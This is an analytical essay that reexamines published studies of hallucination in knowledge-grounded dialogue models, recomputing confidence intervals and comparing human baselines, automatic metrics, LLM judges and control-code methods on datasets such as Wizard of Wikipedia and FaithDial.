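### More disclosure, in one sense or another

According to Dziri and colleagues, GPT-2 and DoHA both hallucinate mainly through disclosure, which they amplify. The percentages are in charts in the study's appendix and in the annotations, which the team released in the same online repository as the *FaithDial* data.

The study's claim could mean that disclosure appears in a larger share of GPT-2's replies than of human replies or, more strongly, that it also makes up a larger share of GPT-2's hallucinations. The first could be true just because GPT-2 hallucinates more. On the reading of the published shares used earlier, about 32% of the human replies in Wizard of Wikipedia were hallucinations that contained disclosure. If disclosure made up the same share of GPT-2's hallucinations as of people's, it would appear in about 41% of GPT-2's replies.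 The same arithmetic gives a rise from 37% to 46% on CMU-DoG and from 39% to 49% on TopicalChat.

The stronger version would be more interesting because it would mean that the models had shifted from unsupported facts toward invented opinions and experiences. Models trained on these datasets do still invent facts. *Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems*, by Dziri and colleagues, includes an exchange in which someone who has never visited New York City asks to hear more about it. The snippet describes the city's five boroughs and their consolidation in 1898. GPT-2, fine-tuned on Wizard of Wikipedia, replies that New York is the most populous state and has "over 46,000 large metropolitan areas". This could mislead someone planning a visit, whereas the claim to be studying cinematography would mislead them only about who they were talking to.

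### Which differences could be chance?

Dziri and colleagues give no margins of error, but it is possible to calculate them from the published table. The usual method treats the human and model replies as two independent random samples. For GPT-2 on Wizard of Wikipedia, let p be the human share of hallucinated replies, 0.620, let q be the model's share, 0.812, and let n be 200, the number of replies in each group. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would typically vary from one pair of samples to another, is

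√[p(1 − p)/n + q(1 − q)/n]

= √[(0.620 × 0.380)/200 + (0.812 × 0.188)/200]

= √(0.001178 + 0.000763)

= 0.044, or 4.4 percentage points.

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed difference. Here that is 19.2 ± 8.6, or 10.6 to 27.8 points, which is well above zero. The same calculation gives these results for the other comparisons.

| Model | Dataset | Human total (%) | Model total (%) | Rise (points) | 95% interval (points) |
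|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Wizard of Wikipedia | 62.0 | 81.2 | 19.2 | 10.6 to 27.8 |
| GPT-2 | CMU-DoG | 66.5 | 81.5 | 15.0 | 6.5 to 23.5 |
| GPT-2 | TopicalChat | 63.9 | 79.0 | 15.1 | 6.4 to 23.8 |
| DoHA | Wizard of Wikipedia | 62.0 | 68.5 | 6.5 | −2.8 to 15.8 |
| DoHA | CMU-DoG | 66.5 | 72.5 | 6.0 | −3.0 to 15.0 |
| DoHA | TopicalChat | 63.9 | 78.0 | 14.1 | 5.3 to 22.9 |

GPT-2's increases in hallucination on all three datasets, and DoHA's on TopicalChat, are larger than sampling error would easily produce. These four increases would also pass the stricter significance threshold used when testing six differences at once. DoHA's increases on Wizard of Wikipedia and CMU-DoG would not pass even the ordinary threshold. The study's general claim that models amplify hallucination is therefore well supported for GPT-2, within the limits of the design, but only partly supported for DoHA.

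DoHA may still amplify hallucination on those two datasets, since both intervals include rises of 15 points, as large as GPT-2's. DoHA's three rises average 8.9 points, with an interval from about 3.6 to 14.1, which is reasonable evidence that it amplifies hallucination on average. Much of that average comes from TopicalChat, however, and the other two rises average 6.3 points, with an interval that just includes zero. Samples of 200 are too small to detect a rise of 6 points reliably.

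On Wizard of Wikipedia, DoHA differed from people more clearly in its mix of full and partial hallucinations than in its total. Full hallucinations were 19.9 points more common in its responses than in human ones, with an interval from 11.2 to 28.6, and partial ones were 13.4 points less common. So although DoHA may have hallucinated no more often than people there, its hallucinations were more likely to contain nothing from the snippet. On TopicalChat, its total was clearly higher than the human one, but neither full nor partial hallucination rose by enough on its own to rule out chance.

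Comparing the two models with each other is in some ways cleaner, because both sets of replies come from test data. DoHA hallucinated 12.7 points less than GPT-2 on Wizard of Wikipedia and 9.0 points less on CMU-DoG, both beyond sampling error, but only 1.0 point less on TopicalChat. Amplification evidently depends on the model as well as the data. DoHA's separate attention to the document may explain the difference, but BART and GPT-2 differ in other ways, and the study did not test plain BART.

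The sample sizes need a small correction that barely affects these results. If each sample had 200 replies, every percentage would be a multiple of 0.5. Both models' percentages are multiples of 0.5 on CMU-DoG and TopicalChat, but on Wizard of Wikipedia they fit 197 replies. Reddy gives the human total for Wizard of Wikipedia as 62.03%, which fits 116 out of 187 replies but no count out of 200. Using 187 and 197 widens the interval for GPT-2 by about 0.2 points on each side.

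These intervals account only for chance variation in which replies the linguists labelled, not for differences between training runs, which can make the same model behave somewhat differently. The six comparisons are also not independent, because both models are compared with the same human sample on each dataset. If the 200 human replies from TopicalChat happened to include unusually few hallucinations, the increases for both models on that dataset would be overestimated.

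### Problems with the human baseline

A more serious problem is that the human replies came from the training data and the model replies from the test data. The caption of the study's table refers to test data, but the row for human replies repeats the figures from the audit of training replies. The linguists never labeled the human replies at the points in the test conversations where the models replied. As a result, A, which is supposed to measure the difference between a model and people, also includes any difference between the two sets of conversations.

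In CMU-DoG and TopicalChat, people had no obvious reason to hallucinate much more in one set than the other, since they worked under the same instructions. Wizard of Wikipedia differs a little because its creators reserved some topics for testing. The study counts 8,690 test replies in that dataset, but Dziri's thesis describes the same experiment as using only the 3,902 on unseen topics. If the thesis is right, GPT-2 and DoHA had to discuss topics absent from their training conversations, while the human baseline came from other topics.

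Unfamiliar topics make the task somewhat harder for DoHA. Prabhumoye and colleagues measured how much the wording of its replies overlapped with that of the human replies, on a scale from 0 to 100. The score fell slightly, from 31.8 on familiar topics to 29.0 on new ones. This measure does not detect unsupported content, so it does not show how much hallucination increased.

If people hallucinated in 73% of test replies on Wizard of Wikipedia instead of 62%, GPT-2's rise would be roughly 8 points, about the most that sampling error could produce. A difference of 11 points between training and test conversations seems unlikely, but nobody in the study checked. Labeling the human replies to the same 200 messages would have settled the question with little extra work.

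The choice of annotators also affects the baseline. Crowdworkers in the second round of the audit found hallucinations in 74.4% of 4,000 human replies from Wizard of Wikipedia. Against that figure, GPT-2's hallucination rate is 6.8 points above the human level instead of 19.2, and DoHA's is 5.9 points below it. With this larger sample, amplification looks modest for GPT-2 and absent for DoHA.

This argument is flawed because the crowdworkers labeled only human replies. They were probably stricter than the linguists, and would probably have found more hallucinations in the models' replies too. Comparing strict labels for people with lenient labels for models makes the models look better than they are. The original comparison avoided this problem because the same two people labeled both sets of replies.

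The linguists passed 38.0% of the human replies as free of hallucination and the crowdworkers passed 25.6%, so the crowdworkers' stricter standard rejected roughly a third of what the linguists would have accepted. If it had rejected the same fraction of the models' acceptable replies, the total hallucination rate would have been about 87% for GPT-2 and 79% for DoHA, or 12.9 and 4.4 points above the human rate. This estimate assumes that the stricter standard affects human and machine replies alike, which may be false. A machine's supported replies could be easier to pass if they stay closer to the snippet's wording. Still, the estimate suggests that strictness alone would remove only about a third of GPT-2's amplification.

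Using the same linguists could still bias the comparison if they knew which replies came from a machine, because they might have judged those more harshly. Dziri and colleagues do not say that they hid the source of each reply. A claim to love surfing, which sounds natural from a person, sounds absurd from GPT-2, even though the definition of support is the same for both. The published agreement scores also cover only the human replies. The linguists may have agreed just as well about the models' replies, but some of these, such as the one comparing McAdams with Waters, look harder to classify than most human ones.

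These problems make the exact size of GPT-2's rise over the human total uncertain, but they don't give a good reason to think there was no rise. They matter more for DoHA, whose measured rises on two datasets are small enough that a modest bias could explain them.

### A larger collection of model replies

The 2021 project on attribution, *Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems*, supplies a far larger set of labels for models' replies. Dziri and colleagues trained four models (GPT-2, DoHA, a controllable model and T5, another general-purpose language model) on each of the three datasets. They collected at least 1,000 test replies for each of the 12 combinations, and 12,288 remained after an automatic filter removed toxic ones.

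Three annotators sorted each reply into one of the project's three classes. The team used the majority label and discarded replies on which all three disagreed. Before the main round, the annotators practiced on two batches of about 100 replies and received feedback on their mistakes. Their agreement was 0.7 by Krippendorff's alpha, which uses the same scale as kappa.

The annotators found 70.1% of the replies not attributable, 23.5% fully attributable and 6.4% generic. "Not attributable" covers replies with any unsupported content, so it corresponds to full and partial hallucinations combined in the later study. Only 30.8% of the controllable model's replies were not attributable, which lowers the average considerably. The four models contributed roughly equal numbers of replies, so the other three must have averaged about 83%.

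That is close to the 79% to 82% the linguists found for GPT-2, and it comes from different annotators and a sample many times larger. It adds to the evidence that ordinary models trained on these datasets produce mostly unsupported replies. With all four models combined, TopicalChat had the highest rate, followed by CMU-DoG and then Wizard of Wikipedia, the same order as DoHA's totals in the 2022 study.

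The collection cannot show amplification, however, because it includes no human replies. Amplification is q(c) − p(c), and these labels supply only q. A model rate of 70% would mean amplification if the human rate were 60%, but a reduction if it were 80%. Published estimates for human Wizard of Wikipedia replies range from 62.0% to 84.4%. Dziri and colleagues rightly hedge when they cite the 2022 study, writing that models can "replicate and perhaps even amplify" unattributable content.

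Using the linguists' human figures to fill the gap would repeat, in reverse, the problem with the crowdworkers' baseline. The average human total across the three datasets is 64.1%, and the three uncontrolled models would be about 19 points above it. But the annotators were different people following different instructions, and if they were stricter than the linguists, that would account for some of the difference.

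These models also used a different decoding setting, nucleus sampling at p = 0.9, which keeps many less probable words that p = 0.6 would discard. That setting alone could produce a difference between the two studies. The three-way scheme merges full and partial hallucinations, so the collection can't show whether the shift toward full hallucination on Wizard of Wikipedia also appears at p = 0.9. Testing for amplification would have required the annotators to label human replies to the same messages, preferably mixed in with the models' replies so that they could not tell which were which.

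## What automatic measures show

A program can score every reply in a dataset, far more than the few hundred that two linguists can label. *Increasing Faithfulness in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue with Controllable Features* (Rashkin, Reitter and colleagues, 2021) used three automatic measures to score 73,571 human training replies from Wizard of Wikipedia and thousands of replies from models trained on that dataset. By these measures, replies from GPT-2 and T5 referred to the speaker slightly more often than human replies did, but they also stayed closer to the snippet.

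The team wanted to steer models toward the snippet with control codes, not to test for amplification, and they trained ordinary versions of GPT-2 and T5 as a baseline. They described the training replies separately, to show how much personal talk the data contained.

### Pronouns, shared words and predicted entailment

The simplest measure is whether a reply contains a first-person singular pronoun such as "I", which is a rough sign of personal stories and opinions. Lexical precision is the share of a reply's words that also appear in the snippet. For predicted entailment, the team used a language-inference classifier, a program that takes two passages and predicts whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. The classifier was the language model RoBERTa, trained on MNLI, a general collection of sentence pairs.

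In one conversation, someone asks whether the boxer George Foreman invented the grill he promotes. According to the snippet, Michael Boehm of Batavia, Illinois, came up with the concept. GPT-2 replies, "he did and it was created by michael boehm of batavia, illinois". Although this answer is wrong, it has no first-person pronoun, and 8 of its 12 words appear in the snippet, for a lexical precision of 0.67.

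### People and uncontrolled models compared

The model figures below come from 3,842 test messages on topics that also appeared in the training data.

| | Human training replies | GPT-2 | T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with a first-person pronoun | 44% | 49.1% | 48.9% |
| Average lexical precision | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Replies with predicted entailment | 23% | 34.2% | 45.1% |

First-person replies rose by about 5 percentage points for both models. Predicted entailment rose by 11 points for GPT-2 and 22 for T5, almost double the human rate. The margin of error for a sample of this size is less than 2 points, so very little of these increases is due to chance.

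As in the linguists' study, the human replies come from the training data and the model replies from the test data. Unfamiliar topics seem to matter little for GPT-2, whose predicted entailment was also 34.2% on topics absent from its training. This eases one worry about the linguists' comparison, which is that the models may have had to discuss only new topics.

The results for two other models varied much more. On new topics, the original model that Dinan and colleagues built for Wizard of Wikipedia did worse than the human training replies on all three measures. It used the first person in 62.4% of replies, and the classifier predicted entailment for 9.5%. On familiar topics, dodecaDialogue, a model trained on several conversation tasks, used the first person in 21.7% of replies, and the classifier predicted entailment for 70.3%. Neither model had controls to keep it faithful, so training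 on human conversations does not by itself determine whether a model amplifies personal talk.

### Why the two GPT-2 results conflict

The linguists judged 32.6% of human replies and 15.3% of GPT-2's to be supported, including uncooperative ones. The classifier labeled 23% of human replies and 34.2% of GPT-2's as supported. Both teams fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wizard of Wikipedia and used nucleus sampling at p = 0.6, so the decoding threshold cannot explain the conflict.

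The two versions of GPT-2 may have behaved differently. Rashkin and colleagues trained theirs for only three passes through the data. They also marked which parts of the input came from the snippet and which from each speaker, and this could have made the model more likely to use the snippet. Alternatively, the automatic measures may score a model's replies too high relative to people's.

Human ratings give reasonable grounds for trusting the measures on model replies. Raters scored 100 replies from each of six models for faithfulness, from 1 to 5, and their scores had a correlation of 0.83 with lexical precision and 0.68 with predicted entailment. But the raters saw no human replies, and the models' average scores ranged widely, from 2.48 to 4.64. The measures could therefore separate good models from bad ones and still misjudge human replies, which paraphrase more.

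This problem affects the pronoun count less, because encyclopedia sentences rarely contain "I" and copying them cannot inflate the count. The count is still only a rough measure of disclosure. It would include a T5 reply that begins "Oh yes, I know that the singer was raised in Compton", which annotators judged fully supported, but miss a wizard's description of a series as "Incredibly well written". The 5-point rise is modest evidence that models amplify disclosure.

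### Copied words can pass for support

Dziri and colleagues published the labeled model replies from their 2021 project as a benchmark called BEGIN, so that researchers could check automatic measures against human judgment. Their own classifiers sorted replies as attributable, not attributable or generic. They scored each classifier by its F1 averaged over the three classes. F1 combines the share of a classifier's labels for a class that are right with the share of that class's cases it finds.

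The best classifier reached 45.9%. RoBERTa trained on MNLI, the kind of classifier behind the predicted-entailment figures, reached 36.4%. Since 70.1% of the replies were not attributable, a program that labeled every reply that way would score about 27%.

This test was somewhat unfair to RoBERTa. It treated the classifier's "neither" answer as a prediction that the reply was generic, although "neither" is the right answer for many unsupported additions. Rashkin and colleagues avoided this by counting both "neither" and "contradiction" as a lack of support.

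The measures are biased toward copied text, which is a more serious problem for the comparison with people. Dziri and colleagues divided the replies into three groups by the average length of the passages they copied from the snippet. On every scoring metric, unsupported replies that copied long passages scored higher on average than supported paraphrases. The classifiers also tended to misclassify unsupported replies as supported when the replies shared many words with the snippet.

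Lexical precision can also be low when the source supports the reply. In one of the corrected replies in *FaithDial*, the wizard answers a question about waves outside the ocean by suggesting lakes and rivers, mentioning standing waves and asking whether the other speaker has ever watched people surf. The snippet supports this reply but contains only 9 of its 27 words, so its lexical precision is 0.33, half the score of GPT-2's wrong answer about the Foreman grill.

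A model that copies more than people do can therefore appear more faithful even if it is less so. Let s be the true share of supported replies, a the fraction of those that a classifier accepts, and b the fraction of unsupported replies that it wrongly accepts. The classifier then reports

s × a + (1 − s) × b.

The linguists' figures give s = 0.326 for people and 0.153 for GPT-2. Suppose the classifier accepts half of people's supported replies and a tenth of their unsupported ones, but 90% and 24% of GPT-2's because GPT-2 copies more. It would then report

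people: 0.326 × 0.50 + 0.674 × 0.10 = 0.230

GPT-2: 0.153 × 0.90 + 0.847 × 0.24 = 0.341.

These results almost exactly match the published 23% and 34.2%, even though true support has halved. The acceptance rates are invented, however, and may be unrealistic. For copying to explain the published figures, the classifier would have to accept GPT-2's unsupported replies more than twice as often as people's, but the linguists found that most of GPT-2's contained nothing from the snippet. Real differences between the two versions of GPT-2 probably explain part of the conflict.

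Automatic measures would help even less with the other two datasets, CMU-DoG and TopicalChat, which have much longer snippets. Dziri and colleagues found that the similarity metrics gave nearly identical scores to supported and unsupported replies in these datasets.

### When a trained critic and human raters disagree

For *FaithDial*, Dziri and colleagues trained a classifier to detect hallucination in dialogue. They trained it on about 14,000 wizard replies that annotators had labeled as hallucinated and 20,000 faithful replies, including many that editors had corrected. They then used it to check replies from T5 models trained on different datasets, and had three people judge each of 200 replies from every model.

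| T5 trained and tested on | Critic: unfaithful (%) | Human raters: hallucinated (%) |
|---|---|---|
| FaithDial | 4.3 | 23.2 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 57.9 | 48.0 |
| CMU-DoG | 95.5 | 68.4 |
| TopicalChat | 95.0 | 71.4 |

The critic missed most of the hallucinations in the first row but overcounted them in the others. One likely reason is that the corrected replies have a recognizable style, including reminders that the speaker is a bot. A model trained on them picks up that style, and the critic may wrongly classify its replies as faithful because of it.

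These errors are large enough to distort any estimate of amplification. The linguists found hallucinations in 63.9% of human replies in TopicalChat. T5's rate is 31 percentage points above that baseline when measured by the critic, but only 7.5 points above it when measured by human raters.

The human ratings for Wizard of Wikipedia also give some support to Rashkin and colleagues' T5 result. Raters found hallucinations in 48.0% of T5's replies, which is 14 percentage points below the rate the linguists found in human replies and further below the rates in the other audits. The raters may have been more lenient than the linguists, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but T5 may well have hallucinated less than the people whose replies it was trained on, even if GPT-2 hallucinated more.

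Another automatic measure, Q², generates questions from a reply and checks whether the snippet gives the same answers. On the *FaithDial* test data, the T5 trained on Wizard of Wikipedia scored 75.2 and the T5 trained on FaithDial scored 79.5, a difference of only 4.3 points. Human raters found hallucinations in 55.8% of the first model's replies and 23.2% of the second's. Dziri and colleagues suspect that partial hallucinations make Q² unreliable, presumably because the snippet can answer questions generated from the supported part of a reply.

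### Large language models as judges

Researchers now often ask a large language model to judge whether a reply is supported. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared one such judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, with older metrics on BEGIN and two other sets of labeled replies. GPT-4o mini agreed most closely with human labels on average, but the *FaithDial* critic scored higher on Wizard of Wikipedia, with an F1 of 0.83 against 0.77.

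The judge also missed many hallucinations. About 82% of the 3,805 TopicalChat replies in the test were hallucinated, or roughly 3,120, but it flagged only 1,993, so it must have missed at least 1,100, more than a third. Its instructions may have contributed, because they let it accept a reply if the differences from the snippet "don't matter from the perspective of factuality", which would be true of many personal remarks.

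Stronger models have done better with more careful methods. In *VISTA*, Lewis, Perrault and colleagues (2025) found that OpenAI's GPT-5 matched the human labels for 70.0% of replies from BEGIN and 64.7% from *FaithDial* when it judged whole replies in one pass. It matched 87.2% and 79.5% with the VISTA method, which splits each reply into separate claims and checks them one by one.

Some of the remaining errors were in the labels. Lewis and colleagues had three linguistics students relabel 227 replies from four datasets. The students disagreed with the original label 26.4% of the time, usually because they found unsupported content that earlier annotators had accepted. VISTA with GPT-5 matched the students' labels for 92.5% of these replies, although labeling every reply unsupported would have matched 83.3%.

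GPT-5 was better at catching personal content than invented facts. It accepted 19% of factual claims that lacked evidence (41 of 213), but only 7% of subjective claims (17 of 227). A study that used it to compare types of hallucination would therefore overstate the share that is disclosure.

Partial hallucinations are probably harder for a judge to catch than full ones, though tests on BEGIN cannot show how often a judge misses each type. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) explains that a check of the whole response can miss an isolated error when the content around it is correct. Judges also miss many hallucinations in other kinds of dialogue. In *Leveraging Low-Level Symbolic Competences for Unsupervised Grounding in Hallucination Detection* (2026), language-model judges of task-oriented conversations were usually right when they flagged a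 reply but overlooked many errors. In *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026), GPT judges missed 90.7% of hallucinations in mental health chatbots' replies.

Missing partial hallucinations would exaggerate GPT-2's amplification on Wizard of Wikipedia, because the human hallucinations there are mostly partial and GPT-2's are mostly full. Suppose a judge catches 90% of full hallucinations but only half of partial ones. From the linguists' percentages, it would report

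people: 0.90 × 19.7 + 0.50 × 42.3 = 38.9%

GPT-2: 0.90 × 66.0 + 0.50 × 15.2 = 67.0%.

The measured rise would be 28.1 points instead of 19.2. A judge that favors copied wording would lower the estimate instead, and language models can have that bias too. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), a language-model judge gave top marks for faithfulness to some interpretations that closely mirrored a person's words but were considered weak or unsupported by human raters. Anyone who uses such a judge to measure amplification would first need to check its error rates on human and model replies separately.

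## Controllable generators

Rashkin and colleagues measured pronouns, word overlap and predicted entailment in the human replies so that they could label the style of each reply in the training data. A model trained with these labels might learn to separate supported replies from personal talk and then produce only the supported kind. Dziri and colleagues included a model of this kind, called CTRL, in their 2022 comparison. On Wizard of Wikipedia it hallucinated far less than people did, but 42% of its replies were uncooperative.

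### How control codes work

A control code is a special token at the start of the model's input. During training, a program measures each human reply and assigns it three codes.

| Code | Value during training | Value when the model generates |
|---|---|---|
| First person | whether the human reply contains a pronoun such as "I" | no first person |
| Word overlap | whether the reply's lexical precision is in the top, middle or bottom third | top third |
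| Entailment | whether the classifier predicts that the snippet entails the reply | entailed |

The wizard's reply that begins "I absolutely love to surf" would get the first-person code. Of its 26 words, 12 appear in the snippet, for a lexical precision of 0.46. The average for human replies is 0.43, so this one would probably fall in the middle third. The classifier would presumably predict no entailment, since the snippet doesn't mention anyone's love of surfing.

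Training then proceeds as usual. Let x be the conversation so far, e the snippet (or evidence), and y the human reply, which consists of n tokens (words or pieces of words). An ordinary model minimizes

−(1/n) Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁, x, e),

and the controlled model minimizes

−(1/n) Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁, x, e, c),

where c stands for the three codes. The loss has no penalty for unsupported content. Training still makes "I absolutely love to surf" more probable, but in the presence of the first-person code. Because the codes carry information about the reply, the model can lower its loss by learning which words go with which codes.

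When the model generates a reply, there is no human reply to measure, so the designers set the codes to the values that indicate the most faithful replies. About 12,000 of the 73,571 training replies had that combination of values.

Fixing the codes creates a mismatch with training. In the training data, the codes described what a person had chosen to write in each response, so if a wizard dropped the snippet to answer a personal question, the codes would reflect that. At generation the codes are the same at every turn, so the model has to use the snippet's words even when responding to a personal question. This may be why it so often copies the snippet instead of answering.

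The name CTRL originally belonged to a general language model that Keskar and colleagues released in 2019. That model learned its codes, which mostly identified the domain of a text, from the very beginning of its training. *Ontology-Driven Control of Conversational Agents with a Use-Case for Job Interview Practice* (2026) puts the number of codes at more than 50. *Controlled Generation for Private Synthetic Text* (2025) gives the underlying formula, in which x is now the whole text:

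P(x | c) = ∏ᵢ P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, c).

The dialogue model is an ordinary GPT-2 or T5, fine-tuned with three codes that mostly describe how a reply relates to its snippet. This follows the method of the 2019 model without using that model.

### Resampling

The codes make faithful replies more likely but do not guarantee them, so Rashkin and colleagues also tried resampling. If a reply uses the first person, has low lexical precision or fails the entailment check, the program discards it and generates another, up to ten attempts. Resampling works on a finished model, so it suits developers who can't retrain theirs.

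The table shows the effect of each technique on T5. The first three measures come from 3,842 test messages on familiar topics. The last three are average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5. Three people rated each of 100 replies per version.

| T5 version | First person (%) | Lexical precision | Predicted entailment (%) | Faithfulness | Objectivity | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncontrolled | 48.9 | 0.64 | 45.1 | 3.66 | 2.82 | 4.84 |
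| Codes | 0.3 | 0.84 | 89.0 | 4.64 | 4.53 | 4.66 |
| Resampling | 22.5 | 0.73 | 74.7 | 4.14 | 3.82 | 4.77 |
| Both | 0.2 | 0.85 | 94.0 | 4.42 | 4.30 | 4.82 |

Resampling alone helped less than the codes. After up to ten attempts, 25.3% of replies still failed the entailment check. If each attempt had passed all the checks as often as the human training replies did, about one time in six, ten independent attempts would all have failed only (5/6)¹⁰, or 16%, of the time, so the attempts were evidently not independent. For some messages, the uncontrolled model probably almost never writes a faithful reply, so resampling doesn't help.

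The automatic scores are biased toward the controlled versions, which were trained on labels from the same measures. The human ratings are better evidence, and they also improved substantially. The control codes lowered relevance by only 0.18 points, although the drop was statistically significant. Adding resampling to the codes restored most of the lost relevance but lowered the faithfulness rating, even though predicted entailment rose.

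Each code also affected more than its own measure. On a separate validation set, the code against first-person language alone raised T5's predicted entailment from 44.4% to 65.1%. In one conversation, a redhead says that growing up was tough but that things are getting better, and the snippet says that red hair occurs naturally in 1–2% of people. With only the code for high word overlap, T5 generates a claim to have red hair and adds the statistic. With all three codes, it generates only the statistic, which is a cold response to someone describing a hard childhood.

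In their later work on attribution, Rashkin and colleagues had annotators check 200 answers from each of several models. The annotators judged 92.4% of the controlled T5's answers fully supported, compared with 39.8% for plain T5 and 15.6% for people. But these annotators had instructions to ignore relevance. In another conversation, someone asks the controlled T5 about a good age to have kids, and it replies that "a good parent may be referred to as a 'good parent'".

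### The linguists' comparison with people

Rashkin and colleagues had not released their source code, so Dziri and colleagues built their own version of the model from GPT-2, following the published details and consulting Rashkin's team. Rashkin's team had collected human ratings only for T5, which also responded better to the control codes. With these codes, predicted entailment reached 89.0% for T5 but 73.8% for GPT-2.

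The two linguists labeled 200 of CTRL's test replies per dataset, as they had for the other models. All figures are percentages of replies, and CTRL's generic share for each dataset is 100% minus the total for the other categories.

| Dataset and source | Full | Partial | Total hallucination | Entailment | Uncooperative | Generic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Wizard of Wikipedia** | | | | | | |
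| Human | 19.7 | 42.3 | 62.0 | 24.1 | 8.5 | 5.3 |
| CTRL | 31.0 | 5.0 | 36.0 | 19.5 | 42.0 | 2.5 |
| **CMU-DoG** | | | | | | |
| Human | 61.4 | 5.1 | 66.5 | 16.2 | 4.1 | 13.2 |
| CTRL | 62.5 | 4.5 | 67.0 | 13.5 | 17.0 | 2.5 |
| **TopicalChat** | | | | | | |
| Human | 46.8 | 17.1 | 63.9 | 22.9 | 0.5 | 12.7 |
| CTRL | 48.5 | 16.7 | 65.2 | 12.1 | 20.7 | 2.0 |

On Wizard of Wikipedia, CTRL hallucinated less than people overall but probably amplified full hallucination, in which a reply contains nothing from the snippet. Its total hallucination rate was 26.0 points lower than in the human replies (95% interval 16.5 to 35.5), but its full hallucination rate was 11.3 points higher (2.8 to 19.8). Partial hallucination almost disappeared, so 86% of CTRL's hallucinations were full, compared with 32% of people's.

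On the other two datasets, CTRL's totals were 0.5 and 1.3 points above the human ones, each with a margin of error of about 9 points. Dziri and colleagues write that the models amplify hallucination "except CTRL on WoW" (Wizard of Wikipedia), and their conclusion extends the claim to models designed to reduce hallucination. These differences are far too small to support that claim for CTRL, and are equally consistent with slight amplification, slight reduction or no change.

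### Reduction or displacement?

CTRL looks more successful when compared with plain GPT-2, which differs mainly in lacking the control codes. CTRL hallucinated less on all three datasets, but most of the reduction was matched by a rise in uncooperative replies. The table shows the differences between the two models in percentage points.

| | Wizard of Wikipedia | CMU-DoG | TopicalChat |
|---|---|---|---|
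| Total hallucination | −45.2 | −14.5 | −13.8 |
| Uncooperative replies | +38.4 | +11.5 | +15.7 |
| Entailment | +7.8 | +8.0 | +5.6 |
| Generic replies | −1.0 | −5.0 | −7.5 |

The codes therefore both reduced hallucination and displaced it. The share of replies that were both supported and cooperative, the most useful kind, rose by about 6 to 8 points on every dataset. Sampling error would not easily explain the rises on Wizard of Wikipedia and CMU-DoG, but the rise on TopicalChat is borderline. Hallucination fell much more on Wizard of Wikipedia than on the other datasets, yet the share of supported and cooperative replies rose hardly any more there. Even on that dataset, people gave slightly more of these replies than CTRL did, although the difference could be due to chance.

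Dziri and colleagues found that most of the uncooperative replies copied large parts of the snippet, and sometimes all of it. An example from Rashkin and colleagues' paper shows how this happens. Two people are discussing the perfume Chanel No. 5, and one says a chemist named Ernest Beaux developed it. The other asks when he made it. According to the snippet, Chanel felt the time was right for a scent that would epitomize the flapper and speak to the liberated spirit of the 1920s.

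Plain T5 answers, "he was making it in the 1920s." This is clumsy, but it gives the other speaker a date. A strict annotator might still reject it, because the snippet doesn't give the date when Beaux made the perfume. Only three of the answer's seven words appear in the snippet, so its lexical precision is 0.43. T5 with controls repeats the snippet word for word. That answer scores 1.00 and is certain to pass as supported, but the person who asked has to work out the date from a remark about flappers.

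The linguists may even have been lenient in judging whether replies were cooperative. When asked for its opinion of cinematography, CTRL replied "You're right", copied nearly the whole definition and added "What about you?" The linguists labeled this reply as entailment, although the other speaker had only asked a question and had said nothing CTRL could agree with.

### How large is the cost?

The designers' relevance ratings suggest that control makes replies slightly worse, while the linguists' labels suggest it makes them much worse. The difference between T5 and GPT-2 might explain some of this, but T5 also did badly when Dziri and colleagues tested it for *FaithDial*. After training on Wizard of Wikipedia, T5 hallucinated in 55.8% of its replies without control and 44.2% with it, according to human raters. But the raters' average score for the cooperativeness of faithful replies, on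 a scale from 1 to 4, fell from 2.97 without control to 1.97 with it.

The wording of the questions probably matters more. The designers asked whether a response was a natural reply to the previous utterance, and a copied sentence on the right topic can seem fairly natural. The *FaithDial* raters judged whether the response was coherent with the previous turn and neither misleading nor unhelpful, which is harder for a copied sentence to satisfy.

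The codes still reduced cooperativeness when both versions were trained on the corrected *FaithDial* replies. Cooperativeness fell from 3.63 to 2.55, while hallucination fell only from 23.2% to 20.8%. With little hallucination left to remove, the codes mostly encouraged copying.

Daheim, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Elastic Weight Removal for Faithful and Abstractive Dialogue Generation*, repeated the test with Flan-T5, a later version of T5 trained on many kinds of instructions. They used the codes for entailment and word overlap but not the one for first person. Three experts judged 218 replies to Wizard of Wikipedia messages. Fully supported replies rose from 72.3% to 85.5%, but cooperativeness fell from 1.74 to 1.58 on a three-point scale, so the trade-off evidently doesn't depend on the first-person code.

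Daheim and colleagues then combined the codes with a second technique. They trained another model on hallucinated replies and subtracted what it had learned from the main model's parameters, giving more weight to the parameters that mattered most for hallucination. This raised the share of supported replies to 96.8%, but cooperativeness fell further, to 1.50, and the experts found even less paraphrasing.

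### From disclosure to edification

Dziri and colleagues report that GPT-2 and DoHA hallucinated mainly through disclosure, whereas the hallucinations that remained in CTRL's replies were mainly edification. They attribute the difference to CTRL's training, which discouraged pronouns and encouraged entailed replies.

The three codes differ in how well they detect unsupported content. A program can identify first-person pronouns almost perfectly, and the controlled T5 nearly stopped using them. No code identifies invented facts directly. The overlap code counts shared words, and the entailment code is the prediction of a classifier that often treats copied words as support. A false statement that uses the snippet's words can therefore have the same codes as a true one, and the model learns to produce both.

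In one of Rashkin and colleagues' examples, someone asks which countries have their own version of *Dancing with the Stars*. The snippet mentions several international series based on a British format but doesn't list any countries. The controlled T5 replies, "british, uk, england, and japan." The reply contains no personal talk, but nothing in the snippet supports including Japan.

Responses can still contain personal disclosure without a first-person pronoun. Asked whether it has ever snowboarded, the controlled GPT-2 responds, "yes, it's popular in the united states." The "yes" claims a personal experience, and the rest fits poorly with the snippet, which describes a decline in the sport's popularity there since 2007. *FaithDial* includes a similar case, in which the controlled T5 calls green "so nice to have" and says that it brings joy and excitement. A search for "I" would not find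 these opinions.

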